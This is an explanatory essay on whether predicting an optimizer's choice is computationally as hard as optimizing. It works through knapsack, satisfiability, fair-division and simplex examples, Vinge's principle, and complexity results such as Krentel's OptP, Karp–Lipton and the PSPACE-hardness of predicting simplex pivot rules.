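# Is predicting an optimizer's choice as hard as optimizing?

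## What it means to predict a choice without making it

An optimizer is a chooser that always picks an available option with the highest value. A route planner that returns the shortest route is an optimizer, and so is the idealised consumer of an economics textbook. A predictor states in advance what a chooser will pick, or gives probabilities for it. It could be a rival firm, a psychologist with a statistical model, or another program. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have all asked how much work the predictor must do compared with the optimizer. Their answers seem to contradict each other because they gave the predictor different information and wanted different outputs from it.

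Some people who discuss machine agents hold that nobody can accurately predict an agent without in effect running it, since a procedure that reproduces all of the agent's outputs is the agent, written differently. Others answer that programmers routinely analyse programs without running them. For example, the textbook recursive program for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, calls itself roughly 40 billion times to produce the fiftieth number, because it keeps recomputing the same small cases. Anyone who has read the code can get the same output with 49 additions.

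The two sides mean different things by "running" an agent. If it means carrying out the agent's own computation step by step, a predictor doesn't need to do it in the Fibonacci case. If it means computing the same answers as the agent, any predictor that is always right does so by definition, but that doesn't determine how much computation it needs.

A better argument for the pessimists is that anyone who predicts an optimizer's choice closely enough to act on the prediction and do about as well has found an excellent option. They must have used a similar method with similar resources, a cruder method with more, or a cleverer one with less. This seems right, but it applies only where the choice really is excellent and the predictor has to name it in full. Someone can bet that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without foreseeing any of its moves. *Models of society are built on models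 of agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about systems that nobody can predict in full without simulating them. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, the current population and the maximum growth rate are enough to calculate an upper limit on the later population without a full run.

### A bag and two ways to pack it

A small packing problem makes these differences concrete. A bag holds a weight of 10, and there are four items to choose from.

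| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The exact optimizer, which always chooses the best option, packs B and C, for a value of 14. The second-best option is A and D, worth 13.

Another chooser follows a rule of thumb: take the item with the best value per unit of weight that still fits, and repeat. It takes A, has no room left for B or C, adds D and ends with 13. This is a bounded chooser, meaning a person or machine that chooses with limited computation, by shortcuts, truncated search or noisy judgment. The term also covers people who have been asked to pack such bags in experiments. To predict the rule-of-thumb chooser, one sorts the items by value per unit of weight and goes down the list once. A thousand items still require only one sort and one pass, although there are $2^{1000}$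 possible sets. The predictor does re-run the chooser's procedure, but that procedure takes little computation.

### What the predictor has to get right

The exact optimizer is easier or harder to predict depending on the question.

Estimating the value the optimizer will reach often takes little computation. If items could be cut into pieces, the best use of the bag would be all of A and four fifths of B, worth 14.6. Whole items cannot beat that, and all the values are whole numbers, so the optimizer gets at most 14. It also gets at least 13, because the rule of thumb reaches 13. Sorting the items once is therefore enough to show that the optimizer's value is 13 or 14, without comparing combinations, and a predictor that can tolerate an error of one unit needs no further computation.

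A good estimate of the value barely helps to predict the whole choice. For example, the packings worth 13 and 14 have no item in common.

Predicting a single part of the choice, such as whether A goes in, is easy for the rule-of-thumb chooser, which takes A whenever the bag can hold it. It is harder for the exact optimizer, whose decision switches back and forth as the weight limit rises. The optimizer takes A at limits of 6 to 8, leaves it out at 9 and 10, takes it at 11 to 13, leaves it out at 14, and takes it from 15 upwards. Each decision depends on how all the other items fit together, which is why yes-or-no predictions about single items, combined in the right way, are enough to rebuild an optimal packing.

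A problem can also have more than one best answer. If the limit is lowered to 9, the best value is 11, which the optimizer can reach with B and D or with C and D. The goal determines the value, that D is packed and that A is left out. Whether the optimizer packs B or C depends on its tie-breaking, the way it chooses between equally good options, which can't be computed from the weights and values. A predictor that has to name the whole packing therefore needs to know something about the optimizer as well as the problem.

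### What the predictor has to go on

Some predictors know only the weights, the values and the limit, and that the chooser wants the highest total value. To predict the optimizer's packing, they have to find a best packing themselves, though they can use any method.

Other predictors have the chooser's program. The program normally shows how the chooser breaks ties, and the predictor never needs much more computation than the chooser, because it can re-run the program. Sometimes it needs far less, as in the Fibonacci case. Whether it can do so in general is a much harder question, since a program may be long, obscure or wasteful in ways that are hard to analyze.

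A predictor may also have only a record of past behaviour. Suppose the record comes from bags with the same four items and limits of 6, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 13. The exact optimizer and the rule-of-thumb chooser pack the same things at all of these limits, provided they break the tie between B and C the same way. They pack different things at 9, 10 and 14. When a bag with limit 10 arrives, a predictor with only this record cannot tell which of the two is packing it, however long the record is. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how well an observer can infer an AI agent's beliefs from what it does, and how reliably those beliefs then predict its behaviour in new situations. When the future resembles the past, though, a record can be the easiest thing to work from, because the predictor need not understand the problem.

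### Hard problems and single cases

Claims that prediction is "as hard as" optimization borrow terms from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. An instance is one concrete case of a problem with all its numbers filled in, so the four-item bag is one instance of the packing problem. *Computational Complexity for Physicists* (Mertens, 2002) explains that the theory measures a method by its worst case, the instance of a given size on which it takes longest. The theory then makes a coarse distinction, counting methods as tractable if they are polynomial, meaning that their time grows like a fixed power of the size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A method that takes $2^n$ steps needs twice as long for every item added, so faster computers soon can't make up for the growth.

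A problem can have a huge number of options and still be easy to solve. In an example from Mertens, a firm wants to connect its offices with the cheapest set of phone lines. With 100 offices, there are more possible networks without loops than atoms in the observable universe. Yet a simple method finds the best one quickly by repeatedly adding the cheapest line that links an unconnected office to the network. Anyone can therefore predict an exact optimizer's choice by finding the best network themselves. In contrast, nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities.

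P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. Setting a target turns an optimization problem into a yes-or-no problem, such as "is there a packing worth at least 14?" This problem belongs to NP because anyone can check the "yes" by adding up the weights and values of B and C. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, since a machine can try the candidate solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory. Many questions about games belong to PSPACE, for instance whether the first player can force a win within a given number of moves. A "yes" to that question has to hold against every reply the opponent might make, so there is usually no short evidence to check.

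Problems can be compared using a reduction, which is a fast method of solving one problem using a solver for another. If such a method exists, the second problem is at least as hard as the first. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. That problem, the travelling salesman problem, packing a bag and tens of thousands of others all reduce to each other, so either all of them have a fast method or none does.

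Hardness is a property of an infinite family of instances that one method must handle, not of any single bag. A program that prints "B and C" solves the four-item bag at once, and a program with a stored list of answers solves any finite collection of bags. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time method fails on infinitely many bags, because a stored list could patch a finite number of failures. The proof does not identify which bags those are, and they may be rare in practice. With 100 items and a limit of 1,000, a table of about 100,000 entries yields the best packing; the hard bags have weights and values with many digits. Mertens goes further and calls it a common observation that hard problems are typically easy to solve, with the really hard instances appearing only when someone tunes the parameters to critical values. Similarly, a hardness proof about predicting optimizers rules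 out a fast predictor that is right about every instance, but not one that is right about nearly all the instances anyone meets.

### What the proofs take for granted

A reduction from optimizing to predicting needs no unproved assumption. If questioning a predictor lets us find the best option with little computation of our own, then predicting is at least as hard as optimizing. The further claim that both are slow does need an assumption, usually that P and NP are different. For problems as hard as anything in PSPACE, the weaker assumption that P and PSPACE are different is enough.

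Whether P equals NP is still open, as Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026. He believes the two differ and expects no proof in his lifetime. He also warns against reading too much into either answer, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and P could differ from NP while existing solvers work fine on the problems people care about. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. Researchers have treated this algebraic analogue of P versus NP as a warm-up for the original problem since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

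A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), has been refuted. It concerns satisfiability (SAT), which *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes using on/off switches and a list of rules of the form "switch 4 is on or switch 7 is off". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. In k-SAT, no rule mentions more than k switches. Trying every setting of n switches takes $2^n$ steps. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant $c > 0$ every method for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$, about as long as trying every setting of a fixed fraction of the switches.

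In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both proved it false. The provenance statement of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model, which found it on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's bound, as Fortnow reports it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a product of two factors. One is merely polynomial in the number of switches n and the number of rules m. The other, which dominates, is

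$$2^{C\,n\,g(n)}, \qquad \text{where } g(n)=\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

and C is a constant that depends only on k. The same algorithm even counts the settings that work. Since $g(n)$ shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for any constant c. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

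The new running time is still far more than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that the result also gives no faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithms take roughly $2^n$ time, or for Subset Sum, where they take roughly $2^{n/2}$, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Subset Sum is the special case of the packing problem in which every item's value equals its weight, so the refutation doesn't give a faster general way to pack a bag either.

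Results that assumed ETH can no longer rely on it, though they may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a hypothesis from 1990 instead, which states that no algorithm solves SAT in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on inputs of length L, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, and many of the old lower bounds still hold under it with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Proofs about prediction that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected.

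The refutation also doesn't speed up any practical computation. The saving grows so slowly, and the constants in the formula are so large, that it appears only on inputs far too large to arise in practice. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ switches and rules. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof and found that, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the running time it guarantees beats trying every setting only once the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Anthropic's algorithm does somewhat better. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved it until, for counting solutions with one rule per switch, it would overtake the best earlier methods at about $2^{420}$ rules,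 still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, he estimates the crossover at $2^{8.6\cdot10^9}$ switches and shows that no algorithm built on the same plan can have a crossover below about $2^{6000}$.

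## Proofs that predicting an exact optimizer is as hard as optimizing

Suppose a predictor is given only the items' weights and values and the bag's weight limit, and always outputs the packing that an exact optimizer will choose. That packing is optimal, because an exact optimizer never chooses anything else, so anyone with the predictor can optimize by copying its output. Predicting the whole choice on every instance therefore can't be faster than the fastest possible way of optimizing, apart from the time needed to copy the answer.

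### Vinge's point about better players

To know exactly what a cleverer character would do, an author would have to be just as clever. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces his account of how the editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

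Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, turned this into a general principle. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped found, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

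Deep Blue was not an exact optimizer, since nobody can compute the best move in most chess positions. The argument still works because it only compares how well the predictor and Deep Blue play, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of computation. In a comment below the entry, one reader objects that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program on paper. That is true, but this person could also play as well as Deep Blue, though very slowly.

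The argument also applies only to predicting moves, not outcomes. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky predicts that a friend will get him to the airport, without predicting a single turn or even knowing where in the city they start. An example on Arbital is RandomBlue, a player that draws each move at random from the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move is therefore bad news if Deep Blue made it, but good news if RandomBlue did. Copying a player requires a predictor that names a single move. Someone who gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5% is perfectly calibrated but learns nothing about how to play.

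### One question per item

A weaker predictor says only whether the optimizer packs a given item. If items A to D weigh 6, 5, 5 and 4 and the bag's limit is 10, four such answers, one for each item, are enough to fill the bag to its limit.

| Question | Items still open | Limit | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A in? | A, B, C, D | 10 | no | discard A |
| Is B in? | B, C, D | 10 | yes | pack B, lower the limit to 5 |
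| Is C in? | C, D | 5 | yes | pack C, lower the limit to 0 |
| Is D in? | D | 0 | no | discard D |

Finding the optimal choice from a hundred items takes a hundred questions to the predictor, one per item, and some subtraction. A fast predictor of single items would therefore give a fast optimizer, so this is a reduction from optimizing to predicting.

Every question after the first is about an altered bag, partly because of ties. With a limit of 9, B and D are as good as C and D. Suppose the optimizer tosses a coin to choose between them each time. If all four questions were about the original bag, the answer for B could be a correct "no" on an occasion when the optimizer took C, and the answer for C could be a correct "no" on an occasion when it took B. Only D would end up in the bag. Altering the bag prevents this. After a "no" for B, B is removed, and the optimizer has to take C and D.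 After a "yes", B is packed and the remaining limit is 4, so D still fits but C doesn't.

The same reasoning works for any bag. A "yes" means that some best packing of the current bag contains the item, and a "no" means that some best packing leaves it out, so packing or discarding the item accordingly loses nothing. If the optimizer always breaks ties in the same way, all the questions can be about the original bag, provided the predictor can answer for every item. A predictor that can answer only for the first item on the list still needs the altered bags.

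The problem also stays hard when there are no ties. In lecture notes, Trevisan (2010) presents a theorem of Valiant and Vazirani about satisfiability, the problem with on/off switches and rules. If a fast method could find the solution whenever there is exactly one, a fast randomized method could solve satisfiability in general. The proof adds random conditions that rule out some of the solutions. With a suitable number of conditions, there is a fair chance that exactly one solution remains.

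In other problems, altering the instance can make the method fail. *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is $\Delta_2^P$-complete* (Gupta and Seetharaman, 2026) studies how to divide indivisible items among people. A person's maximin share is the most she could be sure of if she split the items into one bundle per person and then received the bundle she liked least. Suppose a predictor can tell whether some division gives everyone at least her share. If we assign the first item to someone and ask about the remaining items, the predictor uses shares based on fewer items, so its answer doesn't tell us whether everyone can still get her original share. The method works again if the predictor takes the original shares as fixed inputs.

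### How much a single bit can contain

In 1988 Mark Krentel introduced a class of problems for exact optimizers, OptP, in *The complexity of optimization problems* (1988). It contains the functions of the form

$$h(x)=\max_{|y|\le p(|x|)} f(x,y)$$

and the same with a minimum. Here x is the instance, y runs over all candidate choices up to a polynomial length p, and f is a score that one can compute in polynomial time. This is the definition that Reith and Vollmer, in *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae*, use. For a bag, y is a list of items and f is their total value, or 0 if they are too heavy. The function gives the best score and not the best choice, but one can write the choice into the last digits of the score, which also breaks ties.

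Krentel showed that packing a bag (the knapsack problem) is complete for OptP, meaning that any problem in OptP can be translated into a bag whose best value gives the answer. He also showed that a single maximization can replace a long chain of NP questions, even when each question depends on the earlier answers. Jenner and Torán's *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL* gives the proof. Each candidate is a string of answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, plus evidence for every yes. Its score is the string read as a binary number. A candidate with a false yes is ruled out because no evidence for that answer exists. A false no is allowed, but the candidate then scores lower than one with the same earlier answers and the correct yes in that place, whatever comes after it. The highest score therefore belongs to the true series of answers.

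Predicting even one bit of an optimizer's choice can be hard. Suppose an optimizer sets switches under a list of rules. Its first priority is to turn on switch 1, its second is to turn on switch 2, and so on. If 1 means on and 0 means off, it picks the largest binary number among the settings that obey every rule, called the lexicographically largest satisfying assignment. Krentel proved that deciding whether the last switch is on is complete for $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time with access to an NP solver. This class contains all of NP. Gupta and Seetharaman proved that the fair-division problem is complete for the same class, even with only five people.

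A small example shows how the last switch depends on the others. Suppose there are three switches, with the rules "1 is off or 2 is off", "2 is on or 3 is on" and "2 is off or 3 is off". The allowed settings are 101, 010 and 001, so the optimizer picks 101 and the last switch is on. Adding the rule "1 is off or 3 is off" rules out 101, so the optimizer picks 010 and the last switch is off. In Krentel's proof, the early switches record the chain of answers and the last one records the final result, so predicting the last switch means predicting the result of the whole chain. An argument in *Unary negation* (2013) shows that j questions to an NP solver are enough to find the first j switches, so the early switches need fewer questions.

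Predicting even the first switch is hard. Suppose we take any list of rules, add a new switch at the front, and require that either this switch is off or all the old rules hold. A solver that only has to find some allowed setting can leave the new switch off and stop there. The optimizer turns it on exactly when the old rules have a solution. Jenner and Torán report a result that Watanabe and Toda derived from this construction: if a single question to any solver that finds some allowed setting were always enough to find the best one, then NP would equal co-NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP equals co-NP, which would mean that every "no" answer to an NP question has short evidence, as every "yes" answer does.

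### Predicting the value and predicting the choice

A predictor that gives only the optimal value can also be used to pack the bag, if its values are exact and it still works when items are removed. With all four items available, the best value is 14. Without A it is still 14, so A can go. Without B as well, it falls to 11, so B must stay. The same happens with C. Removing D changes nothing, so five predictions are enough to find the optimal choice, B and C. Stony Brook University's *Subset-sum problems are hard* shows that an even weaker predictor is enough for subset sum, the task of finding numbers on a list that add up to a target. A method that only tells whether such numbers exist can also be used to find them.

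The procedure above needs exact values, because it depends on whether a bag's best value falls at all when an item is removed. That fall may be one unit in a number with hundreds of digits. Fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the best value, but that isn't precise enough to detect such a small fall.

Krentel also compared optimal values by how many questions one must ask an NP solver to find them. The largest group of mutual friends among 1,000 people has a size between 1 and 1,000, so someone who keeps halving the range finds it in 10 questions. The length of the shortest tour through a list of cities can have so many digits that halving takes a polynomial number of questions. Chen and Toda's *On the Complexity of Computing Optimal Solutions* summarizes his result that, unless P equals NP, the tour length is strictly harder to compute than the group size. If about $c\log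 n$ questions were always enough to find the tour length, there would be only about $n^c$ possible series of answers, and one could try them all without a solver and check where each one leads.

Tie-breaking can make predicting an optimizer's actual choice harder than optimizing. Suppose an optimizer regards all allowed settings of the switches as equally good. Buhrman, Kadin and Thierauf point out in *Functions Computable with Nonadaptive Queries to NP* that the difficulty depends on which setting it picks. A polynomial number of NP questions is enough to find the lexicographically smallest setting. Toda proved that finding the middle setting in lexicographic order is as hard as problems that depend on counting solutions, which complexity theorists believe are much harder. Ties don't matter to someone who questions a predictor only to find a best option.

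### Partly correct predictions

A predictor that may get some items wrong could be faster. Sheldon and Young (2018), in *Hamming Approximation of NP Witnesses*, study how many errors a faster predictor would have to make. They write a solution as a string of n bits and count the bits where the prediction differs, which is the Hamming distance. The prediction need not be a valid solution, and it counts as good if it is close to at least one correct solution. Predicting an exact optimizer's choice with the same accuracy is at least as hard, because that choice is itself a correct solution.

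Coin tosses get half the bits right on average. For several standard problems, no fast method can guarantee much more than half. Sheldon and Young prove that if P differs from NP, then for every constant $\varepsilon>0$ no polynomial-time method always comes within

$$\frac{n}{2}-n^{\varepsilon}$$

errors of a solution to 3-SAT. The same holds for finding the largest group of mutual friends, for finding the fewest points of a network that touch every link (a minimum vertex cover), and for some other problems. A method that was sure to get 51% of the bits right on every instance would thus prove that P equals NP.

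The proof makes many copies of one bit. For example, if a formula has 10 switches and $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, we add 100 new switches, with rules that force each of them to match switch 1. The predictor must then get at least 66 of the 110 switches right. At most 10 of these are original switches, so at least 56 of the copies are right, and a majority vote among the copies gives a correct value for switch 1. We then fix switch 1 at that value, simplify the formula and repeat this for the next switch, as with the items in the bag.

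For some of these problems, it is easy to guarantee that at least half the predictions are right. If a network of n points is known to have a vertex cover of k points, and k is at most n/2, predicting that no point is in the cover gives at most k errors. If k is larger, predicting that every point is in the cover gives fewer than n/2 errors. Sheldon and Young also have a method that works without knowing k. It first solves an easier problem in which points can be "half in" the cover, and every point comes out as 0, 1/2 or 1. Some minimum cover contains all the points with a 1 and none with a 0, so predicting that the points with 1/2 or 1 are in the cover and the rest are not gives at most n/2 errors. For 3-SAT, Sheldon and Young left open whether a fast method can guarantee half.

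For specially built problems even half is too much to ask. Take any NP-complete problem whose instances one can pad with extra information without changing the answer, as one can with all the natural ones known. Sheldon and Young show that there is a way of writing down its solutions for which, if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method always comes within

$$\frac{n}{2}+\sqrt{\alpha n\log n}$$

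errors, for any constant $\alpha>0$. Earlier researchers had built such problems with error-correcting codes, which let one recover a whole solution from a copy with nearly half its bits wrong. Those proofs stopped short of n/2.

Sheldon and Young repeatedly eliminate candidate solutions. If a prediction is guaranteed to be within this distance of some solution, they can rule out every string farther from the prediction. That removes only a small share of the strings, roughly one in $n^{4\alpha}$. They then number the remaining candidates consecutively and ask for a prediction on the same problem, with its solutions written as these numbers. After polynomially many rounds, few enough candidates remain to check one by one. Because of the renumbering, the argument doesn't carry over to natural problems, where a bit stands for a particular switch or item.

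Tossing n coins comes within this distance nearly every time, failing with probability roughly $1/n^{4\alpha}$. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only methods that never fail. Coin tossing is also close to the limit, because if a fast randomized method failed about n times less often on every instance, fast randomized methods could solve all of NP.

### Unlimited preparation

Someone might spend years building a predictor that then answers quickly. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved this way, where the preparation may take any amount of time but the finished predictor must have polynomial size and answer in polynomial time. Formally, there is one fixed polynomial-size circuit of logic gates for each input length, no matter how it was found. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that a polynomial-time program with a polynomial-length advice string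 for each input length can solve exactly the same problems.

The Karp–Lipton theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that extends NP. An NP problem is to decide whether there is a y that passes some test. At the second level, the problem may be to decide whether there is a y such that every z passes (the class $\Sigma_2$), or whether for every y there is a z that passes ($\Pi_2$). Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" adds a level, and most complexity theorists expect all the levels to be different. The theorem states that if NP is contained in P/poly, then $\Sigma_2=\Pi_2$ and the hierarchy collapses to its second level. Karp and Lipton proved a collapse to the third level, and Sipser improved it to the second, according to Georgia Tech's *Karp-Lipton Theorems*.

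The proof in Trevisan's notes uses the item-by-item method again. If small circuits can answer NP questions, one can chain them together to fix a solution one bit at a time. This gives a small circuit C that outputs a solution whenever one exists. A $\Pi_2$ question has the form "for every y, is there a z that passes the test?" One can instead ask whether there is a small circuit C such that, for every y, C's output on y passes. The test checks C's output, so C doesn't have to be known to be correct. The new question begins with "there is", so it belongs to $\Sigma_2$.

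This means that unless the hierarchy collapses, no fixed family of polynomial-size predictors can be right about an exact optimizer on every bag. This holds whether people designed the predictors by hand or trained them at enormous expense. Assuming that the hierarchy doesn't collapse is stronger than assuming that P differs from NP, because the hierarchy might collapse even if they differ. The theorem is about how predictor size must grow with the number of items, so it doesn't rule out a usable predictor for all bags with up to 100 items.

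Knowing the items in advance doesn't help in general either. It does for the four-item bag, because the items weigh 20 in total and a table with 21 entries covers every whole-number limit that matters. But *The Hardness of Solving Subset Sum with Preprocessing* (Lobstein, 1990) proves that even if the list of numbers is fixed and can be preprocessed, no polynomial-time method can handle every target unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. *CVP Is NP-Complete for Principal Cyclotomic Ideals* (Liu, Feng and Pan, 2026) proves a similar result for regular grids of points in many dimensions, where the task is to tell whether some grid point lies within a given distance of a target. The paper constructs one grid for each input size. Even after unlimited time studying the grid, someone who can store only a polynomial number of bits can't answer every later question in polynomial time unless NP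 is contained in P/poly.

The limit on size is essential. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) describes an exponentially large structure that finds the nearest grid point in polynomial time. Similarly, subset sum has an exponentially large decision tree in which every path from the first question to an answer is short.

### Where the proofs stop

All of these results need a predictor that is right, or accurate to a guaranteed degree, on every instance. A randomized predictor that gives a correct value for the first switch with 51% probability on every instance is about as useful as a perfect one, because one can run it many times and take the majority answer. Repetition doesn't help if the predictor is always right on 99% of instances and always wrong on the rest, and the item-by-item method may lead straight to the instances it gets wrong. Even if its errors were independent,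 100 predictions in a row would all be correct only about 37% of the time.

Hard problems can also be easy to solve for large classes of inputs. In subset sum, when the n numbers have more than about $n^2$ binary digits each, a polynomial-time method finds the hidden subset in almost all cases.

The proofs also apply only to exact optimizers. Copying a bounded chooser, such as the rule-of-thumb packer, gives only the solution that chooser would have found. It takes separate proofs to show whether a particular search procedure is harder to predict than its problem is to solve, and experiments to measure how accurately trained networks can imitate chess engines.

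For some families of problems, optimizing and predicting are both easy. Mertens gives the example of assigning $n$ tasks to $n$ workers at the lowest total cost. There are $n!$ assignments, but a known algorithm finds the best one in about $n^3$ steps. The travelling salesman problem is almost the same and uses the same kind of cost table, but the assignment has to form a single round trip.

For switches and rules, Reith and Vollmer give a complete list. They fix the types of rule that may occur and ask for the lexicographically largest allowed setting. The problem takes polynomial time if all the rules

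- involve at most two switches each, or combine such conditions, as in the three-switch example;
- have the form "if these switches are all on, then that one is on", or forbid some switches from all being on together;
- are the mirror image of this, with on and off exchanged;
- require an odd number, or an even number, of certain switches to be on; or
- allow the setting in which every switch is on.

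If the rule types fit none of these descriptions, the problem is as hard as anything in OptP.

The difficulty of the last case on the list depends on the optimizer's goal. Reith and Vollmer describe rules that each cover three switches and allow either all three on, or exactly one of the first two on and the third off. If the goal is to turn switches on, the optimizer turns them all on, which is easy to predict. If the goal is to turn them off, in order of priority, predicting the optimizer's whole choice is as hard as any problem in OptP.

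## Proofs that predicting a search procedure can be harder than solving its problem

An optimization problem can be easy to solve even when a particular program that solves it is hard to predict, because the program may have to search for a long time to determine which of several best solutions it returns. For example, fast methods can find a best solution to every linear program, but predicting which one the simplex method will find with Dantzig's pivot rule is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

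### Corners and pivot rules

A linear program is the problem of maximizing a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Suppose a workshop makes red and blue paint. It can sell at most 3 litres of red and 8 of blue, and it has 10 hours of working time. A litre of red takes two hours and earns 2, while a litre of blue takes one hour and earns 1. The workshop can make fractions of a litre, whereas an item in the packing problem is either in the bag or not.

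On a graph with red on one axis and blue on the other, the possible plans fill a region with five corners. One of the corners is always a best plan.

| Red | Blue | Profit if blue earns 1 | Profit if blue earns 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in the late 1940s, starts at a corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better corner until none of the neighbouring corners is better. If several edges lead to better corners, a pivot rule picks one. Dantzig's rule raises the variable that adds the most profit per unit. With this rule, the method starts with no paint and first raises red to 3 litres, because red earns more per litre. It then raises blue to 4 litres, which uses up the hours, and stops with a profit of 10.

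Another pivot rule picks the step with the greatest total improvement. It starts with 8 litres of blue, which earn 8, instead of 3 litres of red, which earn 6. Then it adds a litre of red and also stops at a profit of 10. Solving the problem by other means shows that the best profit is 10, but not which of the two plans a given rule will end with.

In this example, anyone can find out by following two steps. Larger linear programs can have exponentially many corners, and Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method can visit exponentially many of them. Other methods, beginning with Khachiyan's in 1979, always find a best solution in polynomial time.

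### Predicting the final solution

*The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Fearnley and Savani, 2014) proves that predicting which solution the simplex method finds with Dantzig's rule is PSPACE-complete. Given a linear program, a starting corner and one variable, the predictor must decide whether that variable is in the basis of the final solution. The basis is the set of variables, possibly including unused amounts such as leftover hours, that may be nonzero at a corner.

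A predictor needs only polynomial memory, because it can re-run the method and store only the current corner. Conversely, any problem solvable with polynomial memory translates into a question about the outcome of such a run. So unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time predictor is right about every linear program. The theorem holds no matter how the method breaks ties between variables that would raise the profit equally fast.

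A predictor can re-run the simplex method, so predicting what it does can be hard only because the method can take exponentially many steps. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2014) uses this reasoning to show that if it is PSPACE-complete to tell whether a pivot rule will visit a given corner, that rule can't always finish in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE.

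A long run can still be easy to predict. Disser and Skutella (2018), in *The Simplex Algorithm Is NP-Mighty*, give the example of a program that counts down to zero from a number with many digits, which takes a very long time but has an obvious result. They show that the simplex method's long runs can be more informative. Given a list of numbers, they build a network in which the method searches for the cheapest way to send goods from one point to another. The method uses one particular link at some stage if and only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Even predicting the number of steps the method takes is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

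### A planner that always finds a best policy

Fearnley and Savani derived their theorem from one about planning in Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a set of states, each with a choice of actions. An action brings a reward and moves the agent to another state, sometimes at random. A policy assigns one action to every state.

Policy iteration starts with any policy and improves it step by step. For the current policy $\sigma$, the planner computes $\mathrm{Val}^{\sigma}(s)$, the total reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The appeal of an action a in that state is

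$$\mathrm{Appeal}^{\sigma}(a)=r(a)+\sum_{s'}p(s',a)\,\mathrm{Val}^{\sigma}(s')-\mathrm{Val}^{\sigma}(s)$$

where r(a) is the reward and p(s′,a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. This is what the agent would gain by taking the action once and then going back to its old policy. (The formula is for processes in which the long-run average reward is zero, as it is in the proof.) If the appeal is positive, switching to the action improves the policy. The planner in the theorem always makes the switch with the highest appeal, and stops when no action has a positive appeal.

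The final policy is always optimal, so this planner is an exact optimizer. Each switch corresponds to one step of the simplex method with Dantzig's rule on a related linear program. Solving that program with a faster method gives an optimal policy in polynomial time. But Fearnley and Savani proved that deciding whether this planner's final policy uses a given action is PSPACE-complete.

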